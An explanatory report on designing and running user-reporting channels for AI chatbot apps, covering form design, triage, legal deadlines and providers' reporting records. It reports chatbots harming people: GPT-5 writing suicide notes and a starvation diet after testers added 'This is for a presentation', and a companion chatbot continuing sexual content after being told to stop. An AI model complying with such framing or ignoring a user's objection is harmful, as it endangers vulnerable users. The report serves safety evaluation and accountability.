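A fixed list is quick to use, and the developer can sort reports without reading them all first. But users may report mostly what the list suggests. "Other" and the text box are there for problems that none of the reasons above quite covers, such as a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight reasons, with "Other" last, and advise keeping the ones about harm even if people rarely use them.

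The form lists the harm options first because a user on a small phone may not scroll. Most complaints will probably be about quality, so most users will have to read past three lines that don't apply to them. Ordering the options by frequency would be faster for those users but could push the harm options off the screen. Whichever order the developer chooses should be the same on the phone and the website.

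The first reason mentions extreme dieting because most of the eBay users who compared general lists with lists written for a specific feature found the specific ones more relevant. A company with several AI features couldn't easily compare reports across them if each feature had its own list, but the fitness app has only one chatbot.

If users can choose several reasons, they don't have to pick between, for example, "harmful" and "wrong" when an output is both. Most people who used the prototype didn't realize they could choose more than one, so the instruction needs to be explicit. The developer also needs a rule for reports with mixed reasons, and the safest is to treat a report as a safety report if any of its reasons concerns harm.

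Users will still pick the wrong reason. A parent might tick "Wrong or misleading" and write that the app told their daughter to stop eating. The developer can run the comments through a classifier or a keyword rule and group any report that mentions self-harm or starvation with the safety reports. Choosing the legal reason should open a short extra page that asks for contact details and the subject of the complaint. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, legal forms usually had more steps and too much text, which would put off someone who only wanted to report bad diet advice.

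#### The text box

A comment can explain a harm that the answer alone doesn't reveal, as when the user's sister knows about an eating disorder. But comments take time to write and read, and may contain private details that the developer has to protect. Requiring a comment would probably produce more explanations but fewer reports, because people who don't want to write may close the form without sending it. Several of the eBay users found it odd that nothing was required, and one suggested that the word "optional" gives people an excuse not to comment. For safety reports, losing a report is worse than getting a short one, so comments should stay optional.

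When the user picks a reason related to harm, the form could show a hint in the text box, such as "Who could this hurt, and how?" The WeAudit tests described earlier suggest that the answers help the people who read the reports. The hint might discourage someone who can't put the problem into words, but the downside is small if answering is optional.

The form doesn't ask for a screenshot. Most of the eBay users thought the option could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it. The app can find the reported answer on its own server anyway. In an app that handles images, asking for screenshots could also lead users to make new copies of illegal material.

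#### Consent to send the conversation

Earlier messages can help show whether an answer is harmful, so the developer would like the whole conversation. But it may contain health details that the user never meant to show to a person. The eBay users generally expected the app to send the answer with their report, but only two mentioned that it might send other data, such as their location or purchase history. One user was unhappy to learn that a record of the session would be sent too.

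The form therefore sends the reported answer and the message before it automatically, with a notice next to the button explaining this, and asks permission before sending the rest of the conversation. Some users won't share it, so the developer will have to judge a few reports without enough context. Sending everything by default would avoid that but might deter people with the most sensitive conversations from reporting. As a compromise, the developer can ask for the rest later if a report looks serious.

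Anonymous reports involve a similar tradeoff. Most of the eBay users weren't worried about including their user ID, and some preferred it because the company could then contact them. People discussing self-harm may be more worried. The fitness app could let users leave out their names, but then it couldn't ask them any questions.

#### The confirmation

Some of the eBay users doubted that anyone would read their feedback, so a clear confirmation may encourage them to report again. Frik and colleagues advise thanking users without promising a personal reply. Two people running an app can realistically do that, but Apple's rule calls for timely responses to concerns, and someone who reports a threat wants to know what happened. The developer could send a brief update if the report leads to a change and the user has agreed to be contacted.

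The message in the model form includes a promise that a person will read the report, which the app should make only if it is true. After an ordinary thumbs-down, the app should just say thank you. The helpline number is there because without it, a user might assume that the report had alerted someone who could help immediately. The number may seem out of place to someone reporting an offensive joke, so the app could show it only with reports about harm.

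Frik and colleagues also recommend letting users withdraw a report for 5 to 10 seconds after sending it, in case they tapped the wrong button or wrote something in anger. But many of the eBay users didn't notice this option, so making "Cancel" easy to find before sending is more important.

#### People who don't use the app

An AI image can harm someone who has never used the app that made it. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many posing as everyday services such as AI workout coaches. Under certain conditions, the apps let users turn uploaded photos of people into explicit images. The operators of such a network are unlikely to act on a complaint, so a victim would do better to report the app to Apple or Google. But users can also misuse a legitimate photo editor,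 and its developer may first hear about it from the person in the picture. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) lists nonconsensual intimate images among the new safety challenges that AI features bring to apps on Google Play.

Someone shown in a harmful generated image may not have an account with the app, so they can't use a report button below each answer. A form that requires an account would make them join the service that harmed them. The developer needs a public reporting page that works without a login. The page should collect where the image appeared, who is in it and how to reach the person reporting, and it should accept a link or a description in place of the image. Apple also requires published contact information, which is another reason to keep the page current.

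Relatives need this page too, because they may recognize a harm that the user doesn't. A text-only app like the fitness app may get few other reports through it, but the page is easy to set up.

A reporting page that anyone can use will attract spam and false complaints. Someone could claim to be the person in an image to get a rival's work removed. Requiring proof of identity would stop some of this, but a frightened person would have to send something like a passport scan to a company they have no reason to trust. The developer could hide a reported intimate image first and check the claim afterwards, because a wrongly hidden image is easy to restore.

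## Handling reports, from first review to legal deadlines

When a report arrives, the app should first save the answer exactly as the user saw it. The developer can't recover it by asking the model the same question again, because the model may well answer differently, and a harmless second answer doesn't prove the user wrong. The record also needs the message before the answer, the time, the exact version of the model, the developer's instructions to it, any classifier scores and the provider's ID for the request. The reason and comment from the report form belong there too, and so does the rest of the conversation if the user agreed to share it. (Suspected CSAM goes straight into its own review and reporting process instead.)

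### From report to test case

The developer should sort reports by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. A report from a user who has eaten nothing for four days comes before one from a user who got an offensive joke, even if the joke was reported first. The reasons on the form and the keyword rule for comments can sort most reports, but someone still has to glance at every one.

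A reviewer then reads the answer in context, decides whether it breaks the content policy and, if so, records which rule it broke. If an answer is clearly harmful but no rule forbids it, the developer should update the policy to cover it.

Deleting a chatbot's bad answer does little good because the user has usually read it already, whereas a social network's moderator can delete a bad post before most people see it. The developer can instead post a correction in the same chat, change the chatbot's instructions so that the mistake doesn't recur, or adjust a threshold. Restricting an account makes sense only when the user was trying to get harmful material. People who report a bad answer share part of their own conversation, and they will stop reporting if the developer punishes them for what it contains.

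The developer should tell the reporter the outcome where possible. The developer should also tell anyone who loses access to an account or to their content which rule they broke and how to appeal. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. In the fitness app, each owner would hear appeals against the other's decisions.

Finally, the developer adds confirmed cases to the app's test messages, after removing names and other personal details. For each case, the developer should also add a similar message that the app ought to allow. Otherwise, a developer who acts on a report about a 600-calorie plan might not notice that the chatbot now refuses to discuss dieting at all. Reported cases should stay separate from the random samples the developer uses to estimate recall and precision, because users don't report at random.

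### Reviewing reports in Coop

Coop, ROOST's free review console, handles most of these steps. The developer first defines the kinds of content Coop will receive. ROOST's examples come from social networks and marketplaces, so the fitness app's owners would have to define a "chatbot answer" with fields for the prompt and the model version. Once the app is set up, its server can send user reports to Coop automatically, according to ROOST's *User Guide*.

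Coop keeps reports in queues. ROOST's *Coop User Guide* explains that a reviewer who opens a queue gets the oldest report first and that two reviewers never get the same one. Urgent reports therefore need their own queue, which reviewers have to remember to open first. The reviewer sees who sent the report and why, how many reports the item has received, and the developer's policy. They can close the report, move it to another queue or choose an action that the developer has defined, such as sending a warning. For these developer-defined actions, Coop sends a request to the developer's server, and the developer has to write the code that carries them out.

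To protect reviewers, Coop can blur images, show them in grayscale and mute videos. It also hides child safety cases from reviewers who don't have permission to see them. In version 1.0, an administrator can require reviewers to select a policy reason before they act, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. On an appeal, the reviewer sees the policies cited and the user's reasons, then upholds or overturns the original decision. ROOST's *Appeals* adds that Coop sends the result back to the app, which has to tell the user.

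ROOST reports that an unnamed organization with tens of millions of users estimates it has cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95% since moving to Coop. A small developer who pays nothing for such tools wouldn't save money by switching. Developers who don't want to host Coop themselves can use a hosted version from the company Musubi, according to ROOST's *Coop*. For a text-only app with two reviewers, a shared inbox that tracks tickets would probably be enough at first. Coop becomes worth setting up when an app handles images or has a larger team of reviewers.

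### A week of 300 reports

Suppose the fitness app has grown and now receives 300 reports a week. The figures below are invented, and a developer should replace the times with their own.

| Work | Number | Minutes each | Hours | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at every report | 300 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Same working day |
| Reports that someone may be in danger | 6 | 30 | 3 | Within an hour during working hours |
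| Other safety reports | 54 | 10 | 9 | Two working days |
| Legal notices | 15 | 20 | 5 | Confirm receipt at once; decide within a week, or sooner if the law says so |
| Quality complaints | 180, of which the owners read 40 | 1.5 | 1 | Automatic thanks |
| Spam and duplicates | 45 | – | – | Count and close at first look |
| Appeals against earlier decisions | 5 | 12 | 1 | One week |

The work takes 21.5 hours a week, a little over a quarter of the two owners' time if each works 40 hours. If a bad model update doubled the number of reports and appeals, the work would take about 42 hours, more than half of their time. They would then do better to group similar reports and fix the shared cause before answering each one.

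Weekends cause more trouble than the total number of reports. If nobody works from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, reports arriving at a steady rate will build up for 63 hours. About 112 will be waiting on Monday morning, and about two of them will be urgent. In a single queue sorted by age, an urgent report sent just before 9 a.m. on Monday would wait nearly eight hours while one person worked through the others. With a separate urgent queue, an owner could open it within minutes of arriving. Checking that queue at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday would also cut the longest wait from 63 hours to 15, the same as on an ordinary weeknight. Even 15 hours is far too long for someone in immediate danger, so the confirmation message still needs its helpline number.

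An urgent report might come through the public reporting page: "It gave my sister a 600-calorie diet. She's been in hospital for anorexia." The reporter isn't the user, so the owner shouldn't reveal anything from the sister's chats or even confirm that she has an account. The owner can thank the reporter, send general advice on getting help, and have the app show the sister a helpline number and stop giving her low-calorie plans. The app shouldn't tell her that someone reported it, because she could easily guess who did.

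### Passing a case between developer and provider

A provider can also raise a problem. OpenAI may warn a developer about a user or block that user, and the safety identifier connects the notice to an account in the app. Because the identifier is hashed, the developer needs a private table that links each one to a user. According to OpenAI, developers can route warnings and deactivation notices about individual identifiers to their own investigation or support teams. The fitness app's owners could send them to the urgent queue, look up the account and read the logged messages before deciding whether to restrict the account themselves.

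Sending user identifiers can keep the app online for other users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates as high or critical risk for cyberattacks. If suspicious activity passes a threshold and the developer hasn't sent identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the developer's whole organization. If the developer has sent them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A developer who thinks the cutoff was a mistake can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

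Blocks on individual users under the checks OpenAI added with GPT-5 are harsher because OpenAI can't lift them. The blocked user gets an error on every later request, and OpenAI expects the developer to stop them from opening a new account. The developer can hear an appeal but can't restore the user's access to OpenAI's model, so the app's support replies shouldn't promise that. The replies also shouldn't accuse anyone too quickly, because OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

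OpenAI's safety identifiers don't carry over between its text, image and voice interfaces, so the developer has to send the same one to each. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. A plain hash of an email address offers little privacy, because anyone who knows the address can calculate the same hash. Including a secret key in the calculation is safer.

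Developers who reach models through an intermediary should check what it forwards. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its service passes the label to OpenAI and Meta as a safety identifier and to Anthropic as a user ID. The limit is 64 characters, and one of Vercel's interfaces cuts off anything longer. The common SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, so if the developer puts "user_" in front, that interface removes the last five characters, and a search for the shortened label in the developer's table will find nothing.

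Users have a much weaker connection to the provider. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from the fitness app may want to tell OpenAI, perhaps because the app's owners haven't replied, but OpenAI's safety guidance for developers doesn't describe a direct way to do so. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* invites people to report illegal or harmful content they find "on our services", but doesn't explain whether that includes apps made by other companies. A user could try OpenAI's form, but they probably don't know which model the app uses, and OpenAI would struggle to find the conversation without a request ID or safety identifier.

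The developer is therefore the only dependable route. Developers can contact OpenAI's support about blocked access and report safety and security problems through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. In its guidance, OpenAI invites developers to use the program to report anything they notice while building on its models. Before forwarding a user's complaint, a developer should ask the user's permission and remove personal details.

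### Using reports to check a classifier

Reports can also help a developer estimate how much a classifier misses. Suppose the fitness app is trying out a new classifier that logs its verdicts but doesn't block anything. The owners confirm half of the 60 safety reports they get each week, so after two weeks they have 60 valid reports, each about a different answer. They check the logs and find that the classifier flagged 45 of those answers. Its recall on reported harms is therefore 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The 15 answers it missed are good candidates for the test set.

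This check takes little extra work because the owners had to review the reports anyway. But it works only if the classifier doesn't affect what users can report. If the app had blocked the 45 flagged answers, nobody would have seen or reported them. The owners would have received only the 15 reports about answers the classifier missed, and the same calculation would give a recall of zero. The best time for the check is before the developer turns on blocking. Severe harms are an exception, because it would be indefensible to leave instructions for suicide on the screen to measure a classifier.

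The estimate can also be badly wrong if users report some harms more than others. In this made-up example, there are 1,000 harmful answers in the two weeks.

| | Harmful answers | Flagged | Reported | Reported and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 200 | 190 | 40 | 38 |
| Dangerous diet plans | 800 | 280 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 | 60 | 45 |

Users reported a fifth of the insults but only one in 40 of the diet plans, perhaps because many users wanted the plans. The classifier catches most insults but misses most diet plans, so its recall is 75% on reported answers but 47% on all harmful answers. The owners can see part of the problem by calculating recall separately for each kind of harm, which gives 38 out of 40 for reported insults and 7 out of 20 for reported diet plans. They need labeled samples of ordinary traffic to learn that diet plans make up most of the harm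 and to find harms that nobody reports.

### What the law requires

The duties and deadlines for a legal notice depend mainly on whether the app stores or shows its users' content and on which countries those users are in.

| Law | Main services covered | Duties on reports | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 16 | Hosting services of any size | An easy electronic way to report illegal content; a timely decision, which the service must send to the reporter | February 2024 |
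| US Take It Down Act | Public sites and apps that mainly host users' content | Remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 for the removal rule |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users can see one another's content, and search services | Ways to report content and complain; swift removal of illegal content on services that host it | March 2025 for illegal content |

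Article 16 lets anyone notify a hosting service of content they believe is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) lists what a notice should contain: a substantiated explanation, a web address, the sender's identity and a statement of good faith. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the service can no longer say it didn't know, and it may become liable if it fails to act.

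A private chat may fall outside Article 16 of the DSA, which applies to hosting services. The DSA defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. A chatbot's answer comes from the service itself, and an outsider can't give the web address of a conversation that only one person can open. But many apps also store users' messages and uploaded photos, which looks much more like hosting. If the fitness app added a page where users publish their meal plans, it would more clearly be hosting users' content and should offer a proper notice form.

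The European Commission has begun to apply the DSA's strictest rules to AI chatbots. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using its search at 159.1 million. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI must comply by January 2027. It will have to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, both annually and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It will also have to give approved researchers access to data.

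It is less clear what this means for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and the chatbot often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They suggest that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks, as a system related to the search engine.

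The designation also doesn't settle whether Article 16 covers the chats. Sekwenz and colleagues describe Article 16 as applying to search engines, but its text refers only to providers of hosting services. The designation doesn't extend to separate apps built on OpenAI's models, so it gives the fitness app no new duties.

The US Take It Down Act has the shortest deadline: platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers real images and realistic AI-generated ones. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a good-faith statement that the person depicted didn't consent. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The Act is unrelated to NCMEC's Take It Down service for children.

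An image generator that shows each picture only to the person who made it is probably not a forum for users' content, but adding a public gallery could bring it under the act. The 48 hours include weekends, so if the fitness app's owners ran such a gallery and received a request at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deadline would be 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before either of them returned to work.

The UK Online Safety Act has no equally simple deadline for ordinary reports. As Parliament passed it in 2023, it mainly covers search services and services on which users can encounter content from other users. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web fits neither description, though a developer with British users should check for later amendments. For the services it covers, the act also has rules on content harmful to children, including material that encourages eating disorders.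 OpenAI has a separate complaint form for people in the UK who think it isn't meeting its duties, and aims to finish reviewing these complaints within 10 business days.

### Helping users write legal notices

Most people don't know which law a piece of content breaks, so a developer might want a language model to help users fill in the reporting form. Sekwenz and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law, for example by inciting hatred or selling drugs. They had to report the illegal posts, choose the legal provision each one broke and explain their choice.

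One group of 150 had no AI help. A second saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For the two groups with help, the researchers set the AI to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
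| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who saw only one suggestion often followed it even when it was wrong, especially if the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. The difference in accuracy when the AI was right could easily be due to chance. If the four percentages are accurate, showing arguments gives better results overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. A developer whose model is nearly always right would gain little from showing arguments and would slow users down.

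Neither kind of help led to better explanations than people wrote alone, and a notice under Article 16 needs a substantiated explanation as well as the right legal category. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, most people in both groups also asked for severe action such as removal (81.5% with one suggestion and 91.7% with arguments; the difference wasn't statistically significant).

The study's main accuracy tests compare the two kinds of help with each other, not with the unaided group, so they don't establish that either is better than no help. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the results can't show whether AI help leads to more false reports. The posts came from an imitation social network. Someone complaining about a private chatbot answer may need different categories, or may have no right to send a DSA notice.

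This is a reason not to let the fitness app's chatbot pick a single legal category for the user. The app gets only 15 legal notices a week, so its owners can ask people what happened and choose the category themselves.

### Learning from many reports together

A reviewer who handles reports one at a time may never notice that 12 of them have the same cause. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system that looks for such patterns. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. Whoever runs the reporting system decides in advance what pattern would trigger action, and combines the reports over time. OpenAI could run one for ChatGPT, a hospital could run one for software it has bought, and a charity could run one for a bank's loan algorithm.

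The model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine proves very little, since some people would have become ill anyway. Later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken down the reports by age and sex as they arrived.

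The fitness app could do something similar with a spreadsheet. Suppose it normally gets four reports a week about fasting advice, and gets 12 in a week after a model update. If the underlying rate were still four and the reports were independent, 12 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 1,100. The owners might track eight kinds of complaint, which makes 416 checks a year. If all eight had the same normal rate, a trigger of 12 would cause a false alarm about every two and a half years, which is acceptable. A trigger of eight would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, or around 21 a year. The owners should also divide the number of reports by the number of answers the app gives, so that they don't mistake growth in users for a worse model.

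Dai and colleagues argue for the idea but don't test a complete system. They know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Parts of the idea have had narrower trials. In one, hospital clinicians wrote notes on errors by an AI tool that records appointments, and researchers grouped the notes to look for errors that might affect patients' safety. Other researchers developed a statistical test that can continuously check reports for groups who suffer more harm, while limiting false alarms. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

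Dai and colleagues accept that reports are a flawed source of data. Some people may organize false complaints, as they do with online reviews, while others may not know they can report or may not bother. Some research suggests statistical methods can partly correct for differences in how often groups report, but these corrections depend on assumptions that a small developer can rarely check. Companies also have little incentive to publish bad findings about their own products, and outside groups often run out of money. Dai and colleagues think these problems call for careful design and practical trials. That seems reasonable for a small app, where counting reports takes almost no effort and a false alarm wastes an afternoon.

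*WeAudit* takes a more active approach by having people look for harms together. Its software lets users compare the images that a model produces for two prompts, such as "a politician giving a speech" and "a politician's secretary giving a speech". They can report a problem, discuss it with others on a forum and see which harms and social groups have received little attention. The report form also asks what a better output would look like, which often makes the complaint clearer even if developers don't adopt the suggested fix.

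The team tested WeAudit for three weeks with 45 people, who used it to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then interviewed 10 people who work on generative AI in industry, who could imagine using the system in their own work. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the reports led to a safer product. The users had agreed to search for problems, so we can't use the study to predict how many reports an app would get from customers who aren't looking for them.

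In early trials of WeAudit, some users relied heavily on the examples they saw and looked for little else, so the finished version draws from 50 examples and favors subjects the user hasn't yet covered. Developers also wanted other people to verify reports because they can't act on everything, but a harm that affects a small group may look unimportant to everyone else. WeAudit therefore asks verifiers whether they can understand why the reporter found the output harmful, even if it wouldn't have bothered them. The fitness app's owners could ask the same question when they disagree about a report, particularly if neither of them has ever had an eating disorder.

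## How the major providers' reporting channels perform

The companies that sell models to developers also run their own chatbots, so they handle user reports too, and they have far more users than the fitness app in the last section. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in April 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative. If one in 10,000 sent a report each week, OpenAI would receive 90,000 reports a week, 300 times as many as the fitness app.

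### What each channel offers

The table compares the reporting channels for ChatGPT and Claude, using mainly OpenAI's help page on reporting content and Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. "Not checked" means the feature may or may not exist.

| Feature | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report button on an answer | Yes: thumbs down, "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern" | On shared conversations; the guide mentions none for private answers | Not checked |
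| Form for people without an account | Public web form that doesn't mention signing in | Form for users and members of the public | Not checked |
| Harm categories | Include violence and self-harm, with separate options for suicide and eating disorders | None in the guide | Not checked |
| Promised reply | A receipt, then the outcome "as appropriate"; no deadline | None in the guide | Not checked |
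| Appeal | By email or through support, for people OpenAI has acted against | For banned users | Not checked |
| Published counts of user reports | EU only, in a spreadsheet (figures not checked) | EU only, for parts of Claude.ai, in a spreadsheet (figures not checked) | Not checked, except in the EU reports discussed below |

Google Play requires chatbot apps to offer in-app reporting, so any of the six companies' chatbots that it distributes should have some kind of report option on Android, though the rule doesn't guarantee that users can find it.

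Reporting content inside ChatGPT starts with the thumbs-down icon, which some eBay users in Frik and colleagues' study skipped when they had a serious problem to report. ChatGPT then puts safety and legal concerns under one option, so OpenAI has to separate them afterwards.

People can also use OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, and include links to the content where available. A relative who saw a dangerous answer in someone else's private chat would have little to attach. Anyone who thinks the content is illegal should explain why and, if possible, name the law. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information, but gathering it is a lot to ask of someone who has just read something frightening.

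Anthropic asks people to email safety problems with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Users can't always provide that, because Claude can answer the same prompt differently. Anthropic's guide also invites complaints about safety measures that get in users' way, while OpenAI's form covers only policy violations and illegal content.

Neither company commits to a deadline. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and tells reporters "as appropriate" whether it took action, so a reporter may never learn the outcome. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface and a US toll-free phone number for general questions from EU users.

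### A test with 20 reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025 and described its method in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, a fictional 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used a VPN to make the account appear to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from training on the conversations.

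On September 16 they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes added "This is for a presentation" to get the chatbot to comply. It wrote fictional suicide notes and suggested what a young person might consider about the time and place of her death. It also stretched a 500-calorie diet over five days, with a warning that this was unsafe without medical supervision.

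The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one at a time. For each, they chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason and then the matching subcategory. In the two weeks they watched Mimi's inbox, OpenAI replied once, seven days after the reports. The reply didn't identify the report it answered, address the harmful content or offer a next step. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI.

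One reply to 20 reports is a poor result, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI replies in general, because all 20 came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. OpenAI may have merged them into one case and sent one answer, which would explain why the reply didn't name a report. That would still be a fault, because the user had no way of knowing the reports had been merged.

CCDH also campaigns on online harm, and its researchers decided which answers counted as harmful. They tested no other provider, so OpenAI's competitors could be better or worse. They measured only replies, and OpenAI could have used a report to change the model without replying.

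None of this explains the missing receipts. A company can send receipts automatically, and OpenAI now tells people on its form to expect one. If automatic receipts had worked in September 2025, Mimi would have had 20 within minutes, even if nobody had read the reports.

When the findings came out, the European Commission was still considering whether to put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, according to *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025). OpenAI has since released newer models, which may answer the same prompts differently. In April 2026, the company was presenting family features and a planned alert to a trusted contact, according to Better Internet for Kids. Such an alert could help a teenager in danger without anyone filing a report, but it wouldn't make OpenAI answer the reports it gets.

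The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI will need annual independent audits and a separate compliance team, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Audits of other large services suggest that poor communication with people who report content is common. In a review by the consultancy KPMG, 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on the rule about timely notification and options for redress, more than on any other rule. OpenAI's auditors may find the same weakness, though it isn't settled how far the new duties apply to ordinary chats.

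### Companion-app users who complained

In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to for friendship, romance or support (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). A few said they had tried to report harmful experiences and had been deflected, blamed or given no answer.

One user said an app's lead developer told people in its forums that they must have prompted the behavior themselves. The user also said the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who were only asking questions. Another user received a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at the companion app Replika, who suggested that the user had probably attempted a jailbreak. A third left the app Nomi.AI because its team became confrontational when people posted about problems on its chat server. A fourth had filed a disability complaint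 against OpenAI and was still waiting after more than a month.

What a user types influences a chatbot's answers, so it is easy to wrongly blame the user for behavior they may have tried to stop. One interviewee had used a companion chatbot to work through emotions. It began expressing a sexual fetish, and nothing the user tried made it stop. With permission, a developer can read the conversation before deciding who started the behavior. Even if the user did, the app still failed by continuing after the user asked it to stop.

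Some of these complaints went to public forums, where each one is bad publicity, so the staff who run the forum have a reason to delete it. A private form avoids that conflict but lacks one of the few advantages of a forum, which is that users can discover that other people have the same problem.

In the disability complaint, a user objected to ChatGPT's safety measures. The chatbot had changed its tone and shown a badge after the user expressed a feeling, which the user felt as a punishment. This user would have nothing to select on a report form that lists only kinds of harmful content. The fitness app's owners could add an option like "The app treated me as if I were at risk", particularly if they plan to show a helpline number at a 1% threshold.

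Eom and colleagues recruited participants from Reddit communities for AI companion users and chose not to verify what they said. Their sample probably leaves out many people who quit after a bad experience. The interviews show how a reporting channel can fail but not how often, and they don't include the companies' side.

### Why 11% isn't an error rate

Anthropic publishes worldwide figures for banned accounts and appeals every six months. The last two columns come from dividing its rounded figures.

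| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.5 |

The last row doesn't show that Anthropic gets 11% of its bans wrong, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who ran 50 spam accounts probably won't appeal every ban, and a student whom Anthropic banned by mistake may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

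If every ban that nobody appealed was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 0.4% of the accounts. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The published figures are consistent with both estimates. The true number could be higher, because reviewers may have rejected valid appeals, or lower, because a reviewer can restore an account as a second chance. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

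The rise from 3% to 11% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. A single faulty rule that banned tens of thousands of people would also raise the rate. The reasons for bans may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 it also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have been banned not for harmful content but because their owners used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

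The company could measure its error rate by having a second reviewer check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If 30 out of 1,000 were wrong, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. Checking 1,000 bans at five minutes each would take one person about two weeks.

The figures also don't measure how well Anthropic handles user reports. A ban can result from a classifier, a user report or an investigation, and the totals don't separate the three.

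OpenAI publishes less on this subject. The headline figures on its transparency page cover child safety reports and government requests for data, but don't include worldwide totals for bans, appeals or user reports. According to its EU report for 2024, a person reviews appeals against account terminations, and a person has usually also reviewed the violations that led to them.

### What the EU reports count

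OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of user notices (reports under Article 16 of the DSA) in spreadsheets that follow an official EU template. These counts leave out most of what each company does, so it is worth reading the covering documents before using the counts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | May–December 2025 |
| Places | EU | EU |
| Services | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users customize), the Developer Forum and Sora 1, a video generator | Some aspects of Claude.ai |
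| Left out | Users outside the EU; apps that developers build on OpenAI's models | Users outside the EU; the rest of Claude.ai; apps that developers build on Claude |

For OpenAI, the main omission is geographic. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Search had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026. That figure covers only people who used the search feature, as Euronews (2025) noted of an earlier count. It can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users worldwide, but the EU has only about 450 million inhabitants, so at least half of those weekly users must live elsewhere.

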